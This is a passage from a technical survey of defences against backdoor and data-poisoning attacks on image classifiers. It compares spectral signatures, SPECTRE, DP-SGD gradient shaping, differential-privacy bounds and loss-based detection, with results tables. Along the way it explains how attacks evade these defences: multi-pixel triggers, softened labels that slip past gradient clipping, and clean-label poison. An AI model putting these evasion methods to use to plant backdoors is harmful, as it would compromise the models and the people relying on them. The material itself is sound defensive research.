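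The gap between the centres of the clean and poisoned images was also smaller than the condition requires. Tran and colleagues published measurements for two attacks, one with planes labelled "bird" and one with cars labelled "cat". The poison raised the class's top singular value by 35% in the first and 85% in the second, and moved the class mean by 6.2 and 7.3 units. If each attack used 500 poisoned images, the number these two triggers needed to work well, the centres were about 68 and 81 units apart. These gaps are about 4 and 5.6 times the largest standard deviation of the clean class, and the condition requires about 8.

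The method still has a good chance of working at such distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. With 500 poisoned images, a gap of about 3.5 standard deviations by itself contributes as much variance as the clean class has in its widest direction, and both attacks produced a larger gap than that.

### What happened on CIFAR-10

Most of the attacks paired a source class with a target class, such as horses labelled "deer" or ships labelled "frog". Tran and colleagues chose four pairs by hand and four at random. The trigger was either a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, in a random colour and position. They also designed a few triggers to look natural, such as a grey pixel on a plane that could pass for cloud or a brown pixel on a car that could pass for dirt.

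They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones in the target class. They call these 5% and 10% attacks, though the poisoned images make up 4.8% and 9.1% of the resulting class. To measure attack success, they put the trigger on 1,000 test images of the source class. The table gives results for five of the 18 triggers they list. The last column shows how often a network trained on clean data gives the target label to the same test images, which is the best result a defence can be expected to achieve.

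| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Network trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 250 | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dog | 500 | 94.3% | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
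| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Across all 36 runs (18 triggers, each with 250 and 500 images), the method removed every poisoned image in 20 and left ten or fewer in 33. The worst case was the bird attack in the first row, where 57 of 250 remained. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points higher than for the network trained on clean data. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92.2% and 93.0%, compared with 92.67% for that network, so losing some clean examples did little harm here.

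The method left the most poisoned images behind in the attacks where the backdoor had worked least well. In the three runs with more than ten poisoned images left, attack success before removal was 74.2%, 83.3% and 89.5%, while most of the other attacks were above 95%. This makes sense if the signature comes from the network learning the trigger, because a half-learned trigger should push the poisoned representations less far from the clean ones. Partial learning also helps explain why the leftover poison did no damage, since a network that had only partly learned the trigger from 250 images was unlikely to learn it from 57.

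VGG, an older image network, gave similar results. Tran and colleagues report only the attacks with 10% poison, because 5% often failed to plant the backdoor in this network. At most 23 of the 500 poisoned images remained, again in one of the runs with the weakest attacks.

### A more varied class, and raw pixels

The condition suggests that the method should work less well when the clean examples of a class vary a lot, because σ is then larger. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and added cars labelled "pets". The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they reversed the attack by labelling pets as cars, between 0 and 6 poisoned images remained. Attack success after retraining was at most 0.3% in all these runs.

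Merging cats and dogs into one class may have added little variance to the late layers, because the network never had to tell them apart, as with the merged digits in the activation clustering experiments. A class can look varied to a person without being spread out in representation space, so the experiment is a weaker test of high variance than it first appears.

Tran and colleagues also tried the method on raw pixel values. It failed, even when they turned off the random flips and shifts normally used in training, so that the trigger stayed in the same place in every image. Changing one pixel affects only three of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and ordinary differences between pictures, such as a bright or dark background, create far more variance than the trigger does. In contrast, the trained network amplifies the trigger and suppresses much of the background.

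Simpler statistics did not cleanly separate poisoned from clean images, even when computed on the representations. The lengths of the vectors differed somewhat between the two groups but overlapped heavily, as did the projections on a random direction. The projections on the top direction were clearly separate.

### When clean variation hides the poison

The method fails if the class varies more in some other direction than along Δ, even if the poison is perfectly separate from the clean data. Suppose the clean cloud is long and thin, with a variance of 100 along its length and 1 across it, and the poison lies 10 units off to the side. The poison is then ten standard deviations away in that direction, where it would be easy to find. But if 125 of 5,125 images are poisoned, the gap raises the variance across the cloud by only about 2.4, to 3.4. The variance along its length is 100, so the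 top direction runs lengthwise and doesn't separate the poison from the clean data.

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that this is common in practice. They repeated the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10, this time with trucks labelled "deer". With 125 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 63% of the time with no defence and 83% of the time after the defender applied spectral signatures and retrained. The defence had evidently removed clean deer and left the poisoned images in place, which raised the poisoned share of the class.

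SPECTRE, the method they propose, first rescales the representations so that the clean cloud becomes round. Statisticians call this whitening. If μ̂ and Σ̂ are estimates of the mean and covariance of the clean examples, the whitened version of a representation *r* is

$$\tilde r = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(r - \hat\mu)$$

After whitening, the clean examples have a variance of about 1 in every direction. In the example above, whitening reduces the variance along the cloud from 100 to 1 and leaves the variance across it at 3.4, so the direction of the poison now has the greatest variance in the class.

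### How SPECTRE estimates the clean covariance

The defender doesn't know which examples are clean. The ordinary covariance of the whole class includes the spread caused by the poison, so whitening with it would shrink that spread along with everything else. Hayase and colleagues therefore use robust estimators, which are designed to come close to the clean mean and covariance even though some of the data are corrupt.

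*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) describes how one such method estimates a mean, assuming that clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction. The method finds the direction of greatest variance and discards points that lie unusually far out along it. It repeats both steps until no direction has too much variance. Tran and colleagues use a similar procedure but make only one pass. Covariance can be estimated on the same principle, using products of pairs of coordinates instead of single coordinates.

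Robust covariance estimation needs on the order of *d*²/ε² examples in *d* dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is far more than the 5,000 images available, so SPECTRE first reduces the representations to their top *k* directions. Too small a *k* may lose the direction of the poison, while too large a *k* includes directions in which the clean examples don't follow a bell curve, which makes the estimate inaccurate. No fixed value worked in every case. With *k* = 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case, and with *k* = 100 it removed 86.8% on average and 4% in the worst case.

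SPECTRE therefore tries many values of *k*. For each one, it removes the suspects, whitens the data again using the remaining examples, and computes the average outlier score of the whole class. It chooses the *k* with the highest average, since poison stands out most when the estimate of the clean data is good. This raised the average amount of poison removed to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%. SPECTRE also uses these averages to identify the target class, choosing the class with the highest one. This choice was correct for every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time, so SPECTRE doesn't need to remove examples from the other classes.

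### Scoring along more than one direction

After whitening, SPECTRE scores the examples. Tran and colleagues score examples along only the top direction, but the poison's signal can spread over several. An attacker can cause this by dividing the poisoned images into groups and giving each group a different trigger pixel. At test time, the attacker puts all the pixels on the same image, which makes the trigger stronger.

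SPECTRE uses the quantum entropy (QUE) score, which it adapts from the 2019 paper:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde r_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde r_i}{\operatorname{tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert - 1}\right)$$

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened examples in the class, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and *I* is the identity matrix, which is what the covariance would be if the variance were 1 in every direction and the directions were uncorrelated. *Q* weights each direction by how much its variance exceeds 1. Hayase and colleagues set β to 4, so a direction with no excess variance gets a weight of 1, the top direction gets about 55, and a direction with half the top direction's excess gets about 7. Dividing by tr(*Q*) only rescales the scores.

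At β = 0, every direction counts equally, and the score depends only on the length of the whitened vector. This fails when there is little poison, because the one useful direction gets lost among many useless ones. When β is very large, only the top direction counts, as in the original method. Hayase and colleagues show that this can fail too, as in the one-pixel attack with 500 images, where the poison varied so much in several directions that the top direction pointed about 36 degrees away from Δ and didn't separate the two groups. Setting β to 4 handles both cases.

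### What whitening gains in theory

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, later gave a theoretical account of why robust whitening helps. Their theorem was part of a defence for federated learning, but it also applies to ordinary training data. It assumes that clean and poisoned representations each follow a multidimensional bell curve, and it measures the gap in whitened units, so that 1 is the clean standard deviation in the direction of interest. If ρ is that gap, filtering works when

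$$\rho \ge c\,\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon) + \xi}$$

where *c* is a constant and ξ, which must be below 1, limits the variance of the poison relative to that of the clean data. When this holds, filtering can cut the poisoned share from ε to a constant times ε³, or to an even higher power if the gap is larger.

The required gap grows much more slowly than 1/√ε as the poison becomes scarcer. Leaving ξ aside, going from 10% poison to 1% raises it by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 3.2 under Tran and colleagues' condition. One reason is that bell curves have thin tails, so few clean examples lie far from the centre. Another is that whitening makes the variance of the clean data nearly equal in every direction, so the variance added by the gap only has to outweigh the unevenness left by estimation errors, rather than the natural variance of the clean data as in the original method.

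The theorem is hard to apply to real datasets because it needs on the order of *d*²/ε³ examples, or 2.5 million even with 50 dimensions and 10% poison. The assumption about ξ can also fail, as it did in the attack with one pixel and 500 images, where the poisoned examples generally varied more than the clean ones. Wang and colleagues explain why SPECTRE can find small amounts of poison, but the evidence that it does so on real images comes from experiments.

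### How much better SPECTRE did

Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with spectral signatures and a version of activation clustering on CIFAR-10. Each method removed 1.5 times as many images from the target class as had been poisoned. For activation clustering, the researchers specified which cluster to treat as poisoned and removed that many images from it at random. Chen and colleagues instead use tests to choose a cluster and then treat all of it as poison. The table gives attack success after retraining for some of the pixel attacks.

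| Pixels used in the attack | Poisoned images added | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% |

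Spectral signatures stopped the single-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images but not with 250, although Tran and colleagues had good results with 250 in their own tests. The two experiments used different source classes for the deer attack, so good results against one attack with 250 images evidently don't carry over to every other attack. Adding a second pixel defeated spectral signatures even with 500 images.

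SPECTRE did equally well against a faint wave pattern laid over the whole image. With 500 such images in the training set, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time after filtering with spectral signatures and 0.4% of the time after filtering with SPECTRE. Hayase and colleagues also tested clean-label attacks, in which they made images of deer harder to recognise and added a small patch to each corner. SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in all nine of these tests. Spectral signatures removed all of them in two tests and less than a quarter in each of the other seven.

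Most of the improvement depends on estimating the covariance robustly. Against the single-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed none of them without whitening, 51 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 124 with the robust covariance. Against one attack with wave patterns, ordinary whitening did worse than no whitening, removing 407 of 500 poisoned images instead of 457, while robust whitening removed 493.

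Hayase and colleagues conclude that SPECTRE completely removes the backdoor whenever the benchmark attacks succeed. Their results support this for the attacks they tried, but they tested only on CIFAR-10, with one network design and a single training run per poisoned dataset. They also used the true amount of poison to decide how many images to remove, and a defender would have to guess that amount. Results on other data have been less consistent. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which hides triggers in small synthetic datasets made to replace large ones, found that SPECTRE could separate the poison for pictures of house numbers but was never more than 50% accurate on STL10, another image collection.

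## What does gradient shaping do, and does it stop backdoors?

Gradient shaping doesn't flag any training examples. It only limits how far each one can move the model, so it doesn't need poisoned and clean examples to lie apart in representation space, and it doesn't need an estimate of how many examples to remove. (*Gradient Shaping* is also the title of an unrelated paper from 2023, which describes an attack.)

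### How poisoned gradients differ from clean ones

Hong and colleagues looked for something that the gradients of different kinds of poison have in common. In each epoch they averaged the gradients of the poisoned examples and those of the clean examples, and compared the two averages in length and direction. For direction they used the cosine similarity,

$$\cos = \frac{g_{\text{poison}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert g_{\text{poison}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

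which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

They first tested poison that lowers a model's overall accuracy. They laid a picture of a coat over a picture of a dress at varying strengths and labelled the result "dress". They added 100 of these images to 10,800 clean pictures of dresses and coats, and trained a simple linear model on the mixture. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones, and the cosine similarity between them was below zero, so the two pushed the model in opposing directions. The pattern was clearer when the coat was more visible. The difference in length was larger still in a network that had already learned the clean images, since examples that a model already gets right produce short gradients.

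The backdoor poison, the white square labelled "coat", behaved differently. As the network learned the square, the difference in length between the poisoned and clean gradients faded and their cosine similarity moved towards zero. When the gradients are at right angles, the poison adds a separate rule that training on the clean examples neither strengthens nor weakens, and it no longer undoes what the network learns from those examples.

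These measurements led Hong and colleagues to target both length and direction with gradient shaping.

### DP-SGD

They tested the idea with DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016 to stop models from revealing their training data. DP-SGD makes two changes to ordinary training.

The first is clipping. DP-SGD computes the gradient *g*ᵢ of each example separately and shortens it if it is longer than a limit *C*, the clipping norm:

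$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert / C\right)}$$

With a clipping norm *C* of 1, clipping scales a gradient of length 10 down to length 1 without changing its direction. It leaves gradients shorter than *C* unchanged.

The second change is noise. DP-SGD adds a random vector to the sum of the clipped gradients before it takes a step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bar g_i + \mathcal N(0,\ \lambda^2C^2 I)\right)$$

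Here λ is the noise multiplier. Every entry of the sum gets its own random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation λ*C*. One example can contribute at most *C* to the sum, so λ gives the size of the noise relative to that maximum.

The clipping norm is hard to choose. If it exceeds the length of every gradient, clipping does nothing. If it is shorter than every gradient, all examples have equal influence. This limits the poison, but it also limits the clean examples that the model still gets wrong, which are the most useful for training. Hong and colleagues followed the usual advice and chose values near the median gradient length observed in training.

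None of this helps if the training code itself is malicious. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) built such an attack by altering the code that computes the loss. The altered code creates poisoned inputs during training, and it can also be written to evade defences that suppress outliers.

### One batch by hand

Suppose only two parameters matter. The first affects how the model classifies stop signs in general, and the second matters only when the picture contains a sticker. A batch contains nine clean stop signs, each with the gradient (1, 0), where the second entry is zero because the sign has no sticker. The tenth example is a stop sign with a sticker, labelled "speed limit". Its gradient is (−6, 8), which has length 10.

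Without clipping, the average gradient of the batch is

$$\frac{9\cdot(1,0)+(-6,8)}{10} = (0.3,\ 0.8)$$

The one poisoned example has cancelled two thirds of what the clean examples contribute to the first parameter, and most of the step now goes into the sticker parameter. With a clipping norm of 1, the clean gradients don't change, while the poisoned one shrinks to (−0.6, 0.8). The average becomes

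$$\frac{9\cdot(1,0)+(-0.6,0.8)}{10} = (0.84,\ 0.08)$$

This is close to the (1, 0) that a batch of clean examples would give. But the picture changes when there are several poisoned examples in the same batch:

| Batch of ten | Average gradient without clipping | Average gradient with clipping norm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 clean, 1 poisoned | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.84, 0.08) |
| 7 clean, 3 poisoned | (−1.1, 2.4) | (0.52, 0.24) |
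| 5 clean, 5 poisoned | (−2.5, 4.0) | (0.20, 0.40) |

Clipping limits the contribution of each example, but many poisoned examples can still have a large combined effect. In a batch of *m* examples, *k* poisoned ones can add a vector of length up to *kC*/*m* to the average gradient, and they come close to that maximum when their gradients point in nearly the same direction. With five poisoned examples out of ten, the sticker parameter again gets the larger share of the step. The example slightly overstates how well clipping works, because real clean gradients point in many directions and partly cancel one another.

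Because of the zeros in second place, nothing in the clean data opposes a change to the sticker parameter. Even a contribution of 0.08 can therefore add up over many steps until the model has learned the sticker. When ordinary examples are mislabelled, clean examples pull the same parameters back.

Noise can hide a small contribution. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in each entry of the average has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is more than the 0.08 from one poisoned example but less than the 0.24 from three. Over many steps the noise partly cancels out because its sign is random, while the contributions from the poison keep their direction. This helps an attacker more when poisoned examples appear often. A single one appears only once in each pass through the data, whereas several hundred will appear in many of the batches.

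### Results against poison without a trigger

Hong and colleagues tested DP-SGD against targeted poisoning and against attacks on overall accuracy. They report the accuracy lost with DP-SGD as a relative accuracy drop, which is the loss divided by the clean model's accuracy. For example, a relative drop of 0.48 takes a model from 70% accuracy to about 36%.

Their targeted attack was clean-label, and the attacker had full knowledge of the model. They trained a model on clean data, then retrained it on the same data with poison added. In the one-shot version, the attacker adds a single poisoned example. They tried up to 100 candidate poisons for each target. Their measure of success favoured the attacker, because it counted an attack as successful if any one of these poisons made the model misclassify the target at any point during retraining.

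Without DP-SGD, the one-shot attack succeeded on 46.58% of targets for Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, and on 50% for CIFAR-10. The table shows the results with DP-SGD.

| Data and model | Clipping norm | Noise multiplier | Attack success | Relative accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 0.1 | none | 9.33% | below 0.1 |
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 4.0 | 0.01 | 8.97% | below 0.1 |
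| Clothing, small fully connected network | 1.0 | none | 1.33% | 0.04 |
| Clothing, small fully connected network | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0% | below 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0.1 | none | 21.00% | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | not stated | 0.4 | 21.21% | 0.15 |

On CIFAR-10, gradient shaping seems to have reduced accuracy less with added noise than without it. Noise wouldn't normally improve accuracy, so the setting with noise probably used a looser clipping norm. Even in that setting, the model lost 15% of its accuracy, and the attack still worked on a fifth of the targets.

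They also checked that the gradients changed in the intended way. One attack on Purchase-100 succeeded in ordinary training but failed with DP-SGD. In that attack, the poisoned gradients were on average 7.46 times as long as the clean ones in ordinary training and 1.14 times as long with DP-SGD.

An attacker who could add several poisoned examples did much better, as the calculation above suggests. On Purchase-100, the attack succeeded on more than 94% of targets at every clipping norm. Lowering the clipping norm from 8.0 to 0.1 did raise the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.08 to 5.43, with a relative accuracy drop of only 0.011. But most attackers could easily add five examples to a dataset of 10,000 records.

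Noise strong enough to stop this attack also ruined the model. On logistic regression, a noise multiplier of 0.4 cut the success rate to 7.14% and increased the required number of poisoned examples to 27.5, with a relative accuracy drop of 0.748. On a small neural network, a noise multiplier of 1.0 cut the success rate to zero, with a relative accuracy drop of 0.612. Hong and colleagues attribute this to gradients getting shorter as the model learns while the noise stays the same size, so late in training the noise swamps what the model could still learn from clean examples. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length of the previous epoch. That would give up the privacy guarantee, which a defender concerned only with poisoning doesn't need.

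A defender can't always use DP-SGD in both the original training and the retraining, for example because the original model is too large to train again. Using it in only one of the two stages still gave most of the protection against the one-shot attack. With a clipping norm of 4.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.01, the attack's success rate on Purchase-100 was 17.81% when only the retraining used DP-SGD and 16.67% when only the original training did, compared with 8.97% when both did.

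DP-SGD gave mixed results against attacks on overall accuracy. When the attacker flipped labels at random, with poison equal to 40% of the clean data, a clipping norm of 4.0 reduced the relative accuracy drop from 0.028 to 0.011, but adding noise increased the drop again. DP-SGD failed against the strongest attack of this kind the researchers could find, by Steinhardt and colleagues (2017). The relative drop was 0.178 with ordinary training and 0.217 with a clipping norm of 2.0, and looser clipping norms didn't help either.

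The poison in the stronger attack was 3,970 copies of one picture of a coat and 350 copies of two pictures of dresses. The model fitted these first, reaching over 90% accuracy on the poison and less than 80% on the clean data. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic, and a defender who glanced at the data would surely notice thousands of identical pictures. Still, the poison in a backdoor attack is somewhat similar, because its pictures, though different, all contain the same trigger and pull the model in much the same direction.

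### Tests on backdoors

Hong and colleagues used a backdoor patch only to study gradients, so these experiments don't show whether DP-SGD stops backdoors. Later researchers tested this, and their results look contradictory at first.

Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *HaS-Nets*, put a trigger on 600 pictures of clothing, about 1% of the training set, and trained a small fully connected network with a clipping norm of 4.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.01. Ordinary backdoors succeeded only 10–20% of the time. They then tried to get around the clipping by making the poisoned gradients shorter. They gave the label "coat" a weight of, for example, 40% instead of 100%, and spread the other 60% evenly over the remaining nine classes. With these labels the attack succeeded 63% of the time.

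Such labels might help because they shrink the gradient, which makes clipping less likely to affect it. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient depends on the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the label. At the start of training, a model with ten classes gives each about 10%. For a label that gives "coat" 100%, the difference is 90 percentage points on "coat" and 10 on each other class. For the 40% label, it is 30 points on "coat" and 3.3 on each other class, so the gradient points the same way but is a third as long. The attack needs a dataset that accepts probabilities as labels, so a crowdworker who can only tick one box couldn't carry it out.

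On a convolutional network with more noise, high-confidence labels worked better for the attacker than low-confidence ones. Ali and colleagues explain that noise does the most harm to short gradients. Softening the labels to avoid clipping therefore makes the attack more vulnerable to noise. With a noise multiplier of 1.0, DP-SGD held off the backdoor when 1% of the training data was poisoned, but at 3% the attack succeeded 85.9% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.1% to 81.3% with a noise multiplier of 0.1 and to 86.1% with 1.0. More noise would normally lower accuracy further, so the two figures may have been swapped.

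Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, are more optimistic. They repeated the kind of attack that Gu and colleagues introduced, placing a 4 × 4 pixel patch in the bottom right corner of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. In most experiments, they put the patch on half of the source class and gave those images the target label, so about a third of the CIFAR-10 target class was poisoned. Without a defence, the model was 91.24% accurate and the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time.

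More noise reduced both attack success and accuracy. How much accuracy was lost for a given drop in attack success depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent resisted the backdoor better than RMSProp, a popular alternative, but lost slightly more accuracy. The clipping norm had no consistent effect. At one learning rate, with a small clipping norm and a lot of noise, attack success behaved quite differently than in the other settings. Razmi and colleagues suspect that the model could hardly learn what normal images look like in that setting, but still learned the patch, which is striking and always the same. If so, a defender who simply strengthens the protection can end up with a model that has learned little except the backdoor.

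Their best result for DP-SGD came against a weaker attack, which poisoned 10% of the source class, or 500 images. With the mildest setting they found that kept attack success at or below 1%, the model had an accuracy of 88.67%. This is a relative accuracy drop of about 0.03, far less than the 0.15 that Hong and colleagues measured on the same dataset.

There are two reasons to discount this figure. First, Razmi and colleagues took a large network that others had already trained on other photographs, and trained only its last part on CIFAR-10. Neither the noise nor the poison could therefore affect most of what the network had learned about images. Second, they found the right setting by measuring attack success, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger. They acknowledge that the clipping norm is difficult to choose without knowing the attack.

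The two groups disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers. Both found that DP-SGD with enough noise stops the attack when about 1% of the training set is poisoned, which is 500 images in CIFAR-10, and that the attack succeeds more often as the attacker adds more poison. They differ mainly on how much accuracy DP-SGD loses, and the easier training task explains much of that difference.

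It is less clear that the privacy noise provides the protection. Razmi and colleagues report that Jagielski and Oprea argued in 2021 that differential privacy is not in itself a defence against poisoning, and that the robustness of DP-SGD might come from its other settings. Some of Razmi and colleagues' own results support this. They also tested PATE, which trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and then trains a "student" on labels that the teachers vote for. PATE did best with no noise, and so with no privacy guarantee, as long as the student learned only from inputs on which enough teachers agreed. Hong and colleagues had likewise found protection at noise levels far too low for meaningful privacy. These methods all limit the influence of a small group of examples, and adding noise is one way to do that.

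### How much does differential privacy guarantee?

Differential privacy does come with a mathematical guarantee. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one example, and let *S* be any set of models that training might produce. A training method *M* is differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D')\in S] \le e^{\text{privacy budget}}\cdot \Pr[M(D)\in S]$$

The smaller the privacy budget, the less any one example can change the outcome of training. If *S* is the set of models that misread a particular stickered stop sign, the budget limits how much an attacker can raise the chance of producing a model in *S* by adding one poisoned example.

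For *k* poisoned examples, one can apply the inequality *k* times, changing one example at a time. The factor then becomes

$$e^{\,k\,\times\,\text{privacy budget}}$$

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this to limit how far an attacker can get with *k* examples. To make some outcome τ times as likely, the attacker needs at least

$$k \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\text{privacy budget}}$$

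poisoned examples. Because *k* is in the exponent, the protection wears off quickly. The table assumes that a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of making the error that the attacker wants, and gives the highest chance that the bound allows.

| Poisoned examples | Privacy budget 0.1 | Privacy budget 1 | Privacy budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 7.4% | 55% |
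| 5 | 1.6% | no limit | no limit |
| 10 | 2.7% | no limit | no limit |
| 50 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

DP-SGD satisfies only a weaker form of the definition of differential privacy, which allows a small probability that the inequality fails. Under that form, Ma and colleagues can no longer rule out a perfect attack once the attacker has enough poisoned examples.

The privacy guarantee covers only a handful of poisoned examples, while backdoor attacks typically use hundreds. In the best result of Razmi and colleagues, the privacy budget was 2 and there were 500 poisoned images. The bound guarantees nothing beyond the second poisoned image, yet the attack failed. Ma and colleagues attacked two simpler private methods, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds it to the finished model, and their attacks also did less damage than the theory allows. Either real attacks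 fall well short of the worst case or the bound is too pessimistic, and probably both.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a way to derive a tighter robustness guarantee from DP-SGD. The defender trains many models on the same data, each with different random noise, and counts their predictions for a test image as votes. If a label such as "stop" wins by a wide enough margin, the defender can prove that adding or removing up to *R* training examples could not have changed the result.

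The method calculates the required margin by following each training step, much like the hand calculation above. DP-SGD includes each example in a batch with a fixed probability, so the number of the attacker's examples in a batch is random. Each of them can shift the gradient sum by at most one clipping norm, and the noise has a known size relative to that norm. The method combines these shifts numerically over all the steps, and tracks the whole trade-off between the privacy budget and the probability of failure instead of a single pair of values.

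A guarantee about the training data already helps against a backdoor, because it means the models classify a stickered stop sign as they would have if the attacker had never touched the data. The 2026 method can also cover small changes to the test image, by adding noise to that image before the vote. One experiment with handwritten digits allowed a total change of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1, so this second guarantee wouldn't cover even that one-pixel trigger. The method also requires training many models, and the guarantee can reduce accuracy. The work proves limits but doesn't test the method against actual backdoor attacks.

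### Using training itself to find poison

Private training can also be part of a detector. Du, Jia and Song (2019) observe in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* that clipping and noise keep a model from learning rare examples well. Those examples should then have a high loss after training, so the defender can flag them.

Their main experiments used outliers without a trigger. They mixed pictures of letters into a set of handwritten digits and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. Its loss is the reconstruction error, which should be higher for letters. The table shows how well the loss separated letters from digits, as the area under the precision–recall curve. This measure combines precision and recall over all thresholds, and 100 is perfect.

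| Letters in the training data | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Noise multiplier 1 | Noise multiplier 5 | Noise multiplier 10 | Noise multiplier 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 90.2 | 65.9 |
| 0.5% | 92.1 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 91.9 | 70.3 |
| 5% | 84.3 | 83.9 | 94.9 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 86.6 |
| 10% | 72.2 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 88.5 |

Ordinary training was nearly perfect when 0.1% of the training images were letters and got worse from 0.5% onwards. Du and colleagues note that with batches of 200 images, 0.5% means one letter per batch on average, which is enough for the network to start learning letters. Preventing this took more noise when there were more letters, but too much noise also kept the network from learning the digits. Their theory predicts the same trade-off. A defender doesn't know in advance how much contamination there is, though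 a noise multiplier of 5 did well in every row.

Du and colleagues also ran a small experiment on handwritten digits with backdoor poison and report that private training improved detection there too. Backdoor poison is likely to be harder to detect this way than stray letters, because the trigger gives the network a simple, consistent pattern to learn. Rare but genuine examples also have a high loss, so filtering out high-loss examples will discard some unusual clean data that a model may need.

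Ali and colleagues found the opposite pattern in ordinary training. When they poisoned 600 images in CIFAR-10, loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones within the first two epochs, because the trigger was an easy shortcut to the right label. High loss therefore points to poison only if the noise has kept the model from learning the trigger. Otherwise, a filter that removes high-loss examples will discard difficult clean images and keep the poisoned ones.

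The defence they propose, HaS-Nets, avoids this problem by tracking how the loss changes. After each epoch on the suspect data, the defender trains the model briefly on a small set of trusted examples and measures the loss on every suspect example before and after. Training on trusted stop signs should lower the loss on other genuine stop signs and raise it on stickered ones labelled "speed limit", because it weakens the backdoor. The defender leaves out examples whose loss rises too much and repeats the process. In tests on images, text and sound, this cut attack success from over 90% to less than 15%. HaS-Nets needs a trusted dataset 2–15% of the size of the full training set, while activation clustering, spectral signatures and gradient shaping need none.

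## Which attacks do the two detectors miss, and what do their false alarms cost?

Activation clustering and spectral signatures need no trusted data, but they rely on assumptions about the attack. The table compares what each method needs.

| Requirement | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Latent separability | K-means can split the poisoned examples from the clean ones | The poisoned examples lie far out in the direction of greatest variance |
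| Poison is a minority of its class | The size and silhouette tests treat the smaller cluster as poison | The poisoned examples lie farther from the class mean than the clean ones |
| Enough poisoned examples | The poison gets a cluster of its own | The poison pulls the direction of greatest variance towards itself |
| A known upper limit on the poison | Useful for the cutoff in the size test | Essential, because it sets how many examples to remove |
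| Class labels | K-means splits one class at a time | The defender scores one class at a time |

An attack may break only one of these assumptions. Better statistics can help when poison is scarce, but they can't separate poisoned and clean examples that have the same representations.

### Poison that doesn't stand apart

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) tested spectral signatures on a clean-label attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*. The poisoned images looked like ordinary members of the target class, with no visible trigger. The attack still cut accuracy on source-class images with the trigger added, from 98.7% for a model trained on clean data to 43.7% for the poisoned model.

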